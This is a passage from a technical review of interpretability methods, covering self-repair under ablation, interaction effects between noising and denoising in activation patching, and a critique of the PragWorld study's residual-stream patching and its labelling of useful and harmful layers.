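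Ahmad and colleagues found that the components' contributions followed roughly straight lines, whereas the contribution of a component that switched on only after a failure would stay flat and then bend upwards. Of 81 later neurons and other single directions, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons, so weakening the main neurons weakened the opposition too. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. The sample included only components whose weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so the ratio of 52 to 16 may not hold elsewhere.

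A later component that responds linearly to the main signal can look like an idle backup. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the main signal, with 1 as its normal value, and suppose the component contributes $1-\lambda$ to the answer. It contributes nothing in the intact model, 0.5 when the signal is halved and 1 when the signal is gone. In an ablation study it would appear to be a backup that took over, even though it followed the same rule throughout.

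Layers also often oppose each other in ordinary runs. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven model families. In five of them, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, the two vectors point partly in opposite directions, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Removing a layer's output from the next layer's input shifts the next layer's output towards the missing vector, and in some layers the two then point the same way. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones, though they didn't test this.

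*Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) instead attributes this opposition to a side effect of the MLP's gates. In most recent models, each MLP neuron has a gate, and a closed gate still lets through a small negative multiple of the neuron's input. Across thousands of neurons, this leak subtracts part of almost any direction that the MLP reads, by 15% to 46% on average. The MLP opposed a layer's output from a different token at least as strongly as the output it had actually received at its own token, which is hard to reconcile with selective correction. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan gradually removed the leak while continuing to train Qwen2.5-0.5B, the average cosine rose from −0.18 to +0.02. After the same training with the leak left in place, it was −0.17.

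Some of the apparent repair in ablation studies may therefore be this general damping, which shrinks when there is less to damp. How much is unknown, because Dam and Gopalakrishnan didn't measure effects on a task's answer. It can't explain the Chinchilla results, since McGrath and colleagues describe that model's MLPs as plain two-layer networks. In models without gates, Dam and Gopalakrishnan traced the damping to active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights.

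### Why would training produce this?

Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that sets random activations to zero and so might reward redundancy. But Chinchilla compensates even though DeepMind trained it without dropout and without randomly skipping layers. Dropout is therefore not necessary for the effect, although it could still strengthen it in models that use it. The evidence from neighbouring layers doesn't support the dropout explanation either. Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may be why they found no cancellation in two model families, GPT-2 and Phi.

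McGrath and colleagues conjecture instead that training updates occasionally break a component and so favour networks that tolerate losing one, but they didn't test this.

Rushing and Nanda consider a hypothesis called iterative inference, in which the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer makes an update that tends to reduce the remaining error. When several heads can correct the same error, the earliest one does so and the others don't need to. If a researcher ablates that head, the error remains and a later head corrects it. In support, they found a head in GPT-2 Medium that writes less towards the answer when its own output is added to its input. And when they fed GPT-2 small's backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to copy names. Against the hypothesis, they report informally that ablating some basic heads,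 such as those that attend to the previous token, doesn't seem to trigger repair.

Under each of these accounts, repair can arise even if training did not select for repair itself. For example, a model that relies on suppression to limit its confidence will show repair under ablation.

### Does the ablation create the effect?

Like patching, ablation can produce states that no real input would, and the model was not trained to handle them. Rushing and Nanda initially assumed that self-repair serves a purpose in the model, but they became more cautious after finding that normalisation produces some of it as a side effect. They suggest that other cases may prove equally uninteresting.

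The objection is strongest against zero ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false counterpart, so the neutral value is 2. Setting the neuron to 0 pushes it past the value for "false". This more than reverses the signal on the true statement and strengthens the correct signal on the false one. Ahmad and colleagues point out that zero, mean and resample ablation all change the signal by different amounts on different prompts, which could account for some of the noise in measured repair.

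But an unusual state can't be the whole explanation. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those whose removal disturbed GPT-2 small about as much as removing the name movers. When they removed these sets instead, their ranking identified the backup heads no better than chance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) similarly found that compensation in an image model depended on what the removed block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance. And the straight lines that Ahmad and colleagues found are within the range of activations that real statements produce.

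Compensation also occurs when heads are altered rather than deleted. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, a crude version of what developers do to make models cheaper to run. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54 logits.

The objection matters most to someone asking which layers produce the answer in normal use, but they can rely on direct effects from the intact run instead. Someone who plans to remove a layer permanently can mostly ignore the objection, because the model will then run in the ablated state, even if that state is unnatural.

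### Reading the results of a layer search

A layer with a small total effect can still contribute to the answer. The name movers would look almost dispensable by that measure, although they write much of the answer. Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, deleted every possible combination of up to four or six groups of layers from four models. Except for a few critical groups, usually the first ones, deleting two nearby groups raised the model's loss by more than the sum of the increases from deleting each alone. Removing two layers together can therefore do substantial damage even when each seems unimportant on its own.

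A large direct effect also doesn't show that a layer is necessary, since later layers may restore most of what it wrote. The Pythia results show another problem, which affects searches that use total effects to label layers harmful when the answer improves without them. In the 1B model, some heads added 0.80 logits to the right name's lead, but removing them increased that lead by 0.23. Such a search would label those heads harmful, even though they were writing the right answer and the improvement came from other heads that stopped suppressing it. Measuring the direct effect as well would reveal the conflict, and holding the later heads at their outputs from the intact model would show which of them caused it.

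## Interaction between components: theory and a re-analysis of a known circuit

Later components respond to an ablation, so a component's measured effect can depend on the state of the rest of the model. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues quantify this dependence, the interaction effect, using ordinary patching runs.

### Four outputs from two prompts

Given a clean prompt $p$, a corrupted prompt $p'$ and one component $M$, a researcher can run the model on either prompt and independently set $M$ to its value on either prompt. This gives four outputs: $Y(p)$ and $Y(p')$ from the ordinary runs, $Y(p, M(p'))$ from noising $M$, and $Y(p', M(p))$ from denoising it. In all four runs, later layers compute their activations as usual.

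Denoising measures the pure indirect effect, which is what the component's clean value contributes while everything around it stays corrupted:

$$\text{PIE} = Y(p', M(p)) - Y(p')$$

Noising measures what the model loses when only this component is corrupted, $Y(p) - Y(p, M(p'))$. The interaction is the amount by which noising exceeds denoising:

$$\text{INT} = \big[Y(p) - Y(p, M(p'))\big] - \big[Y(p', M(p)) - Y(p')\big]$$

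So noising gives PIE + INT. The pure direct effect is the change in output when the prompt goes from corrupted to clean but the component keeps its corrupted value:

$$\text{PDE} = Y(p, M(p')) - Y(p')$$

Adding the noising effect to the pure direct effect cancels $Y(p, M(p'))$ and leaves the whole gap between the prompts:

$$Y(p) - Y(p') = \text{PIE} + \text{PDE} + \text{INT}$$

Here, as in the work of Vig and colleagues, a "direct" effect is one that bypasses the component. Noising and denoising both measure what McGrath and colleagues call the component's total effect, but in different contexts.

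The two-layer toy model shows how an interaction can arise. In the earlier version, layer 2 compensated for 70% of any loss in layer 1 on both prompts. Noising and denoising layer 1 then both give 0.6, and the interaction is zero, so compensation alone doesn't produce one. Suppose instead layer 2 compensates only when it reads the clean version of the earlier word. On the corrupted prompt, it writes 0 regardless of layer 1's output.

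| Run | Layer 1 writes | Layer 2 writes | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Clean prompt, layer 1 noised | 0 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Corrupted prompt, layer 1 denoised | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Corrupted prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Denoising gives 2 − 0 = 2, and noising gives 3 − 2.4 = 0.6. The interaction is therefore −1.4. The pure direct effect is 2.4 − 0 = 2.4. The three parts add up to the gap, since 2 + 2.4 − 1.4 = 3.

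Both measurements of layer 1 are correct. Its contribution is 2 when layer 2 is inactive and 0.6 when layer 2 can compensate. A researcher who reports only one has also chosen, perhaps without noticing, a state for the rest of the model.

### When the interaction is large

Let $\Psi(z)$ be the output as a function of the residual stream $z$ that the component writes to. Between the corrupted and the clean prompt, the component's output changes by $\delta_M$ and the rest of the stream by $\delta_B$. If $z'$ is the stream on the corrupted prompt, then

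$$\text{INT} = \Psi(z'+\delta_M+\delta_B) - \Psi(z'+\delta_M) - \Psi(z'+\delta_B) + \Psi(z')$$

If $\Psi$ is affine (a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of $z$), adding $\delta_M$ changes the output by the same amount wherever it starts, and the four terms cancel. Otherwise, applying the fundamental theorem of calculus once along each change gives

$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\,\delta_B, \qquad |\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\|\,\|\delta_B\|\,\max\|\nabla^2\Psi\|$$

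where $\bar{H}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $\Psi$, averaged over the parallelogram between the four points, and the maximum is over the same region. The bound has three factors: how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how curved the later computation is.

In the toy model, write $m$ for layer 1's output and $w$ for the earlier word, which is 1 if clean and 0 if corrupted. The output is

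$$m + w\,(1 + 0.7(2 - m)) = m + 2.4w - 0.7mw$$

The mixed second derivative is −0.7 and the two changes are 2 and 1, so the interaction is −0.7 × 2 × 1 = −1.4. In the earlier version the output was $m + w + 0.7(2-m)$, which has no product of $m$ and $w$.

It follows that a component's own direct effect on the logit difference, which is linear at a fixed normalisation scale, has no interaction term.

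The result also suggests that some benchmarks are too easy. Researchers test circuit-finding methods on models made with Tracr, which compiles simple programs into transformer weights, because the correct circuit is known. In these models, each program variable has its own part of the residual stream, so the effects of changes mostly add together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs and found essentially no interaction at any component in 99 of them. A method that ignores interaction could do well on these programs and still fail on a trained model.

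Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all attention heads in trained models twice, once by noising and once by denoising. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones.

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | one word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
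| Mary and John | the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | a gendered word | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| Mary and John | unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Mary and John | unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | start year ends in 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute the pattern to how similar the prompts are. The same argument would explain why Vig and colleagues, who changed a single gendered word, found that the prompt's direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect.

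However, the wording of the prompts doesn't reliably indicate this similarity. The greater-than prompts differ in only two digits, but the rankings agree no better than they do when every name changes. The bound depends on the distance between activations. The correlation also gives every head equal weight, including the many with effects near zero, whose order is partly noise. A value of 0.10 therefore doesn't mean that the two methods disagree about every important head.

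### The name-copying circuit, measured both ways

The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small (2019) is a good test case because they ablated heads both singly and in groups, which gives other evidence about what each head does. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the circuit's 26 heads on 1,000 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a clean sentence and a corrupted one with the same wording but three unrelated names. The effects below are in units of the logit difference, and ranks are among all 144 heads.

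| Head | Role | Denoising (rank) | Noising (rank) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
| 9.6 | name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 8.6 | steers the name movers | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | +1.236 |
| 5.5 | helps detect the repeated name | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | +1.062 |
| 10.7 | negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | +0.365 |

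Head 9.9 writes the correct name more strongly than any other head when the rest of the model is corrupted. Corrupting it in the clean run lowers the metric by only 0.294, about a ninth of that effect. Head 9.6 is more worrying because noising makes it look like one of the three most harmful heads in the model, even though it copies the correct answer.

Denoising misses different heads. Head 8.6 has the largest effect under noising and practically none under denoising. The corrupted sentence contains neither Mary nor John, so redirecting the name movers' attention there can't favour Mary over John. Denoising also understates the nine heads that detect the repeated name, because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name for later heads to act on. The top 26 heads by denoising include only one of these nine. The top 26 by noising include all nine, but noising ranks the four backup heads that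 most resemble name movers at 15–128, compared with 4–12 under denoising.

These are averages, and the effects vary a lot across prompt pairs. For 22 of the 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising effect is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

Heimersheim and Nanda explained differences between noising and denoising by whether an answer needs both of two components or can rely on either one. A positive interaction is consistent with needing both, and a negative one with needing only one, but the sign doesn't identify a head's role. Heads 5.5 and 10.7 both have positive interactions, although head 5.5 supports the right name and head 10.7 suppresses it. The suppression depends on the steering of the name movers, since ablating head 8.6 halves the harm from head 10.7, from −1.25 to −0.62.

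### Heads that help or hurt depending on the others

When a researcher patches several components at once, their effects on one another matter too. For two components or groups $A$ and $B$, the cross-interaction is the joint loss minus the separate losses:

$$\text{xINT}(A,B) = \text{loss}(A \text{ and } B) - \text{loss}(A) - \text{loss}(B)$$

This term is positive if each component matters more once the other is ablated, as with a component and its backup. INT uses the opposite sign convention, so a backup relationship gives a negative value. Larger groups add a term for every subset of three or more components, so even all the pairwise terms together may not predict the effect of ablating the whole group.

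Replacing the outputs of all 26 circuit heads with their values on the corrupted prompt lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, and the larger ablation also caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 individual pairs. The 118 heads outside the circuit account for this reversal. Ablating them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated.

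Wang and colleagues measured a lead of 3.55 in the intact model. If the lead was similar here, then plausibly ablating the circuit alone left "John" ahead by more than one logit, and ablating the rest brought the two names close to a tie. We would expect roughly this near-tie if every head behaves as it does on a sentence that mentions neither name.

The effects of some single heads also change sign. Backup head 11.2 has an effect of −0.36 in the intact model and +0.24 when the name movers are ablated. Head 10.7, the most harmful head by either method, becomes helpful (+0.27) under the same ablation. Whether a head or layer is helpful or harmful therefore depends on the condition of the rest of the model, which has to be stated.

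A component's interaction with the rest of the model doesn't show which other components are responsible for it, so finding them requires joint ablations. Ablating the name movers changes the effects of backup heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 by at most 0.02, even though all three have negative interactions, which suggest that they duplicate the name movers. Head 10.2 has a much weaker interaction with the rest of the model (−0.07), but ablating the name movers raises its effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

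Additive scores can still be a useful approximation. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) fitted an additive model to ablations of many subsets of primary, backup and negative heads. The model explained about 75% of the variance in held-out subsets. This is better than summing single ablations would suggest, because the fit estimated each head's typical contribution across many states of the other heads.

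### Interaction between layers

The decomposition applies unchanged to a whole attention layer or MLP, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested the early MLPs of GPT-2 small on the greater-than task. They replaced each MLP's output with its average over prompts whose start year ends in 01. This lowered the lead of the valid end years by 0.374 for MLP 1 and 0.517 for MLP 2. Replacing both lowered it by 1.107, 24% more than the sum, so the two apparently overlap in function. When they replaced MLP 0 together with any one of the next three MLPs, the lead instead fell by 0.29 to 0.39 less than the sum, as one would expect if replacing MLP 0 already spoils the input that the other MLP needs.

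More recent models also show large interactions between layers. In the pruning study by Su and colleagues, the change in logits from removing groups of layers together differed from the sum of the separate changes by 50% to 70%. Loss is a curved function of the logits, so changes in loss could fail to add up even if the layers didn't interact. But this mismatch already appears in the logits, so it comes from the network's computation rather than from the loss function.

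As Su and colleagues removed more layers, the sum of the separate loss increases became a worse estimate of the joint increase. In Qwen3-1.7B, the average gap between the two grew from 21% of the joint increase with two groups removed to 50% with six. In Llama-3.1-8B, it grew from 7% to 25%. With three groups removed, pairwise terms accounted for only 52% to 76% of the non-additivity.

Outside the few critical groups, the extra damage from removing two groups together shrank as the distance between them grew, and was close to zero beyond about 10 layers. Su and colleagues tested several explanations. Replacing each removed group with its average update didn't remove the extra damage, so the loss of the groups' usual average output is not the cause. Compensation by later layers is also not a good explanation, because the share of a missing update that later layers restored had a rank correlation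 of only 0.17 with the pairwise terms, compared with 0.72 for distance. The idea that nearby layers do similar work had some support, but the support was clear in only two of the four models.

Nearby layers can also interact in the opposite direction, so that removing them together raises the loss by less than the sum of their separate effects. *Accordion* (2026) studied a model that runs some layers twice. Removing the second pass of layers 7, 8 and 9 one at a time gave increases in loss that added up to 24.65 thousandths of a nat per token, but removing all three together raised it by only 8.07. Across four sets of adjacent layers, the joint increase was 15% to 33% of the sum, compared with 96% to 103% for spaced layers. A layer's second pass may do little without the second passes around it, whereas ordinary neighbouring layers can partly compensate for each other's removal. Distance therefore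 helps predict whether layers interact, but not whether removing them together will raise the loss by more or less than the sum.

Some apparent interaction comes from the choice of score. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers 5 and 15 of GPT-2 Medium, which raised perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) by 5.1% and 5.4% separately and by 11.8% together. That is 1.3 percentage points more than the sum of the separate increases. But if the increases in loss added exactly, perplexity would still rise by about 10.8%, so about 0.3 points of the excess come from measuring perplexity instead of loss.

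Interactions may also depend on depth. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) skipped one layer at a time in Llama 3.1 70B on ten maths problems. Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed what later layers added to the residual stream. Skipping one in the second half changed it much less, although these layers were about equally important for the prediction. This makes strong interactions among late layers less likely, but the experiment doesn't measure interactions, since a later layer can respond to an earlier one without any interaction, as layer 2 does in the first version of the toy model.

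Khemais (2026), in *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation*, derived an exact formula for the interaction between ablations in two different layers. The formula is again an integral of a mixed second derivative. Using it to compute a numerical bound requires bounding the response of every layer in between, which Khemais leaves as an open problem. Khemais tested five name-copying sentences in Qwen2.5-1.5B and could measure an interaction in three.

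The sizes and signs of the effects found for heads don't transfer to the layers that contain them. The circuit heads in layer 10 of GPT-2 small include a name mover, four backups and the most harmful head in the model. Their denoising effects sum to +0.38 and their noising effects to −0.42. These sums are only a rough guide to the effect of the whole attention layer, because the heads interact and the layer has six other heads. But they show how one layer could look useful in one direction of patching and harmful in the other.

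In residual-stream patching, information bypasses the patch only through the unpatched positions. If the researcher replaces every position, nothing bypasses the patch and the interaction is zero. If only some are replaced, attention in later layers can combine clean and corrupted information, and the two patching directions can give different results.

### Reporting the interaction and paying for it

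Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should report interactions instead of trying to eliminate them, a view they take from epidemiology. *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction* (Ikram and VanderWeele, 2015) gives the example of acid reflux, which inflames the oesophagus and can lead to cancer. In the paper's simplified account, the inflammation heals if the reflux stops, so it causes cancer only while the reflux continues. Radiation damage, by contrast, can cause infertility even after the exposure ends. The interaction distinguishes reversible from irreversible damage, which a doctor would want to know.

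Choosing more similar prompts can shrink the interaction in a patching study, but it can also hide components. When the corrupted sentence swaps Mary and John, noising and denoising nearly agree, but head 5.5 and the three other heads of its type all fall outside noising's top 26. With unrelated names, noising ranks head 5.5 second. Using only denoising avoids the interaction term but misses the heads that steer or prepare.

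Reported interactions can also be hard to interpret. In GPT-2 small, they were interpretable partly because Wang and colleagues had already worked out the roles of the heads. In a model where many components share each role, an interaction value would mix several relationships. It would still show that a component's score depends on other components, but not why.

Checking single components for interactions takes fairly little compute. Noising every attention layer and MLP of a 32-layer model takes 66 runs per pair of prompts: 64 patched and two unpatched. Adding denoising brings the total to 130, and the interactions can then be calculated by subtraction. Testing every pair of components takes another 2,016 runs. Testing every subset is impossible. Su and colleagues had to evaluate about 53,000 pruned models even though they grouped layers in twos and removed at most four or six groups.

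If a researcher already knows a set of important components, the method of Gong and colleagues needs only two ablation runs for each remaining candidate. Removing the set changes a candidate's effect by the sum of all interaction terms, of every order, that link the candidate to the set. The method can't separate these terms.

In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) patch random groups of heads while holding some later heads at their unpatched values, so that those later heads can't compensate. From the results, they identify which heads belong in groups with large effects. The number of runs doesn't grow with the number of candidate heads. On the name-copying task, ordinary noising gave the backup heads a group effect of 0.74 and the name movers only 0.14. With later heads held fixed, the effect was 1.16 for the name movers and 0.60 for the backups. The experiments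 covered heads in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, not whole layers.

Patching in both directions is a reasonable minimum for a search over layers. If a layer helps in one direction and hurts in the other, the researcher should report both values and leave the layer unlabelled until joint ablations show which other layers its effect depends on.

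## The PragWorld study: residual-stream patching and the search for useful and harmful layers

A component can help or hurt depending on the state of the rest of the model, so a layer is useful or harmful only relative to a particular test. In the PragWorld study, the source of the question about Noah's oranges, Vashistha and colleagues apply both labels to individual layers. They patch the residual stream, remove single MLPs, and then fine-tune models to strengthen the useful layers or weaken the harmful ones.

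### The conversations and the alterations

The conversations come from two existing datasets. GRICE contains automatically generated dialogues about who put which objects where, while CICERO contains more varied dialogues, such as one between a patient and a doctor. Vashistha and colleagues altered the conversations in seven ways.

| Alteration | Example |
|---|---|
| Negation | Noah didn't leave the oranges there → he did |
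| Variable substitution | the speaker left watermelons → left oranges |
| Variable swap | oranges and watermelons trade places in the dialogue |
| Quantity change | two strawberries → three |
| Quantifier change | all the grapefruits → some of them |
| Logical connective change | apples and oranges → apples or oranges |
| Inconsistent detail | a birthday cake → one that changes colour when people clap |

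The PragWorld study uses 500 cases made by hand from 77 seed conversations. Each case has a yes/no question, and a second author checked every case. The reported percentages are consistent with 98 unaltered conversations and 402 altered ones. For a synthetic set of 2,114 cases, GPT-4 Turbo wrote new conversations modelled on 104 seeds, and a program altered them. The synthetic set has no negations or inconsistent details.

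The main score is robust accuracy, which counts a conversation as correct only if the model answers correctly on the original and all its altered versions. The table shows the three 2024 models that Vashistha and colleagues later patched, before and after ordinary fine-tuning on the synthetic set. The totals follow from the accuracies on yes and no questions.

| Model | "Yes" questions right | "No" questions right | All 500 | Robust accuracy |
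|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 66% | 86% | 75.0% | 49% |
| fine-tuned | 71% | 87% | 77.8% | 52% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% | 95% | 72.6% | 49% |
| fine-tuned | 79% | 84% | 81.4% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48% | 96% | 69.2% | 38% |
| fine-tuned | 70% | 91% | 79.4% | 55% |

These behavioural results are the firmest part of the study. Every model tested made errors when the wording changed slightly, and the best, Llama-3.3-70B, reached a robust accuracy of only 61%. Newer models may do better. In the table, all three models answered "no" too often before fine-tuning, and most of the improvement came on questions whose answer is "yes". This bias matters for the layer labels below.

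### The method that PragWorld cites

Joshi and colleagues measured direct effects in phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from 2023, while holding all other layers fixed. They used 200 of their two-option questions about everyday activities. Phi-2 answered only about 61% of such questions correctly, so they kept the ones it got right.

Layers 0 to 19 had almost no direct effect. The effect began at layer 20 and was largest at layer 26, with a similar pattern across 37 activities. The peaks were less clear when the corrupted prompt was a string of random tokens instead of a matched sequence of steps. Joshi and colleagues suggest that layer 20 initiates the decision, but it may start earlier, because their measure gives a score of zero to any layer that only prepares information for later ones. They describe the result as a weak signal that the reasoning is localised.

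Vashistha and colleagues let the later layers respond to the patch, so their layer numbers can't be compared with these.

### What a residual-stream curve measures

For patching, Vashistha and colleagues keep only pairs of original and altered conversations where the model answers the altered one correctly and gives the opposite answer for the original. They patch the residual stream from the altered run into the original run, one layer at a time, and plot the probability of the correct answer to the altered conversation. They compare this curve with the probability of the same answer in the two unpatched runs.

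PragWorld introduces the measure to find cases where the model's internal states do not reflect an alteration. However, the filter removes those cases, because the internal states must differ somewhere if the model gives opposite answers to the two conversations.

The shape of the curve depends on which positions the patch replaces. Replacing all of them reproduces the altered run at every layer, so the effect can vary by layer only if some positions keep their original states. Vashistha and colleagues write that they replace the "aligned" tokens, and that the altered tokens still have an effect because attention in earlier layers has already spread their influence. This suggests that they patch every token the two conversations share and leave the altered word unpatched. But they don't include positions in their formula or explain how they align conversations of different lengths.

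On this reading, both ends of the curve are fixed. Before the first layer, the shared tokens have the same embeddings in both conversations, so the patch changes nothing and the curve starts at the original run's probability. After the last layer, the patch replaces the state that produces the answer, so the curve ends at the altered run's probability.

The steps in between also have an exact meaning. Let $A$ be the patched positions, $W$ the altered word's positions, $p$ the original conversation and $p'$ the altered one. Layer $\ell$ computes the new states at the patched positions from the old states at both:

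$$x_A^{\ell} = F_\ell\big(x_A^{\ell-1},\, x_W^{\ell-1}\big)$$

If the patch comes just before layer $\ell$, this layer produces

$$F_\ell\big(x_A^{\ell-1}(p'),\, x_W^{\ell-1}(p)\big)$$

If the patch comes just after layer $\ell$, it inserts

$$F_\ell\big(x_A^{\ell-1}(p'),\, x_W^{\ell-1}(p')\big)$$

The two patched runs differ only in which version of the altered word layer $\ell$ reads. If the altered tokens are next to each other, the word's own states are the same in both runs, because they can attend only to earlier positions, which don't differ between the conversations. So a jump at layer 17 measures how much it matters which version of the word layer 17's attention reads when all later layers still read the original.

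These steps add up to the whole gap between the two unpatched runs, so the curve is a reasonable measure of when information about the altered word reaches the rest of the conversation. It doesn't detect layers that move the information onward from there.

Suppose layer 5 copies the altered word's content to a token in the question, and layer 16 copies it from there to the last position. In the table, 1 means the patched run gives the altered conversation's answer, and 0 means it gives the original conversation's answer.

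| Positions replaced | Patch after layers 0–4 | Patch after layers 5–15 | Patch after layer 16 or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All except the altered word | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the altered word | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the last position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All except the altered word and the last position | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The model does the same thing in every row, but the curves rise, fall or stay flat at different layers. In the second row, the curve shows no effect at layer 16, although the answer depends on that layer.

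Two other experiments produced curves like the one in the fourth row. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, studied Laya, a 28-layer model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names to the wrong descriptions and then restored the original states at chosen positions. Restoring the states at the marker tokens, where Laya scores each option, recovered the correct option's lead only from layer 16 on, about where the markers finish taking in information from the names. Restoring the states at the descriptions, the question or the text that the question is about recovered none of it.

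In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, patching a single position changed the probability of the forbidden word by less than 0.01 at every layer up to 17, because later layers could still get the instruction from other positions.

### The published curves

Vashistha and colleagues publish curves for individual conversations, not averages. In the first plot, patches up to layer 16 hardly affect the fine-tuned Phi-3.5, and then its confidence in the altered answer rises sharply at layer 17. The researchers describe the flat part as robustness to patching. If the altered word is unpatched, a simpler explanation is that later layers can still use the original word, so the patch would have little effect even on a model with no special robustness.

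In the second plot, for a conversation that all three models got right, the fine-tuned versions of Phi and Qwen both jump between layers 14 and 15. A third plot, in the supplement, shows the fine-tuned Phi rising sharply after layer 5. Fine-tuned Phi's main jump therefore comes at about layer 5, 15 or 17, depending on the plot, so the plots don't identify a single layer where Phi responds to an alteration.

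This variation may be real. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) patched single tokens in stories about family relations, with sentences such as "John has a sister named Elizabeth". They averaged over up to 30 stories for each model and story length, and found that models generally began to move information between tokens at earlier layers when the chain of relations was longer. PragWorld's conversations also differ in length and in how many facts the answer depends on, so their jumps could well come at different layers.

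Another problem with the supplementary example is that one of the two models must fail the study's own requirement that the answers to the original and altered conversations be opposite. The base model answers only the altered conversation correctly, while the fine-tuned model answers both correctly. If the alteration changes the right answer, the base model must have given the same answer twice, and if it doesn't, the fine-tuned model must have.

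The base model's curve in that plot never rises above 0.2. If the patch includes the last position, the curve must end at the altered run's probability, so the model must have given the correct answer a probability of at most about 0.2. That answer still counted as correct because the other one had a lower probability. Most of the probability would then be on tokens other than "yes" and "no", and the logit difference between the two answers would be a better metric.

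### Why does Llama's curve fall?

The Llama curves don't fit the simple reading. In both the base and the fine-tuned model, confidence in the altered answer rises suddenly at layer 5 and drops sharply between layers 15 and 16. If the patch leaves only the altered word in place, the curve may fall at some layers but must return to the altered run's probability by the last layer.

One explanation is that layer 16's attention makes the altered answer less likely when it reads the altered word, and later layers compensate. Another is that the patch missed both the altered word and the last position. The curve would then rise when the information leaves the word and fall when it reaches the last position, as in the last row of the table above. The depth fits this second explanation, because *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* found a switch after layer 16 in Llama-3.1-8B,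 a model of the same type. The paper also warns that such a curve gives only the latest layer at which the intervention still works.

This kind of error could arise if the two versions of the conversation have different numbers of tokens. If "didn't" is two tokens and "did" is one, every later token shifts by one place, and the code must account for that when it matches positions. But Phi and Qwen show no such fall on the same conversation, so the error would have to affect only Llama, perhaps because its tokeniser splits the text differently. Checking where the curve ends and listing the patched positions would probably show whether this happened.

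The curves come only from conversations that the models handled in a particular way. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, the late residual-stream patch made the forbidden word more likely when the model had obeyed, but lowered its probability by up to 0.15 at layer 24 when the model had disobeyed. A curve from the models' successes in PragWorld may therefore be a poor guide to their failures, which the study set out to explain.

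### Useful and harmful layers

The labels "useful" and "harmful" come from a separate ablation test, not from patching. Vashistha and colleagues set the output of one layer's MLP to zero, let the model answer every question and calculate the accuracy. With $A_\ell$ for the accuracy without the MLP of layer $\ell$ and $A_0$ for the intact model's accuracy, the rule is

$$\text{useful: } A_\ell < A_0 \qquad\qquad \text{harmful: } A_\ell > A_0$$

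Vashistha and colleagues adapted the test from a 2023 study of factual recall by Geva and colleagues, who zeroed ten consecutive MLPs at a single token. The adapted test zeroes one MLP at a time at all "aligned" positions. It isn't clear what the positions are aligned with, since this test needs only one prompt.

In the base version of Phi-3.5, PragWorld lists layers 2, 9 and 16 as useful and layers 5, 6, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 31 as harmful. The model has 32 layers, and only an exact tie would leave a layer unlabeled, yet 22 layers have no label. Those layers probably changed accuracy too little to stand out in the plot, which would mean the authors applied a further threshold without stating it.

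The fine-tuned Phi's patching curve jumped at layer 17, but the ablation labels the same layer harmful in the base model. The two results don't contradict each other, because they come from different models and concern different parts of the layer. The jump measures what the layer's attention reads from the altered word, while the ablation removes the layer's MLP. Patching would not have helped predict the harmful label.

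The effect of the harmful layers varied by type of alteration. It was largest on questions with a changed logical connective and smallest on those with swapped variables. The manual cases average about 57 conversations per type, so at 75% accuracy the standard error for one type is nearly 6 percentage points.

### How large must a rise be?

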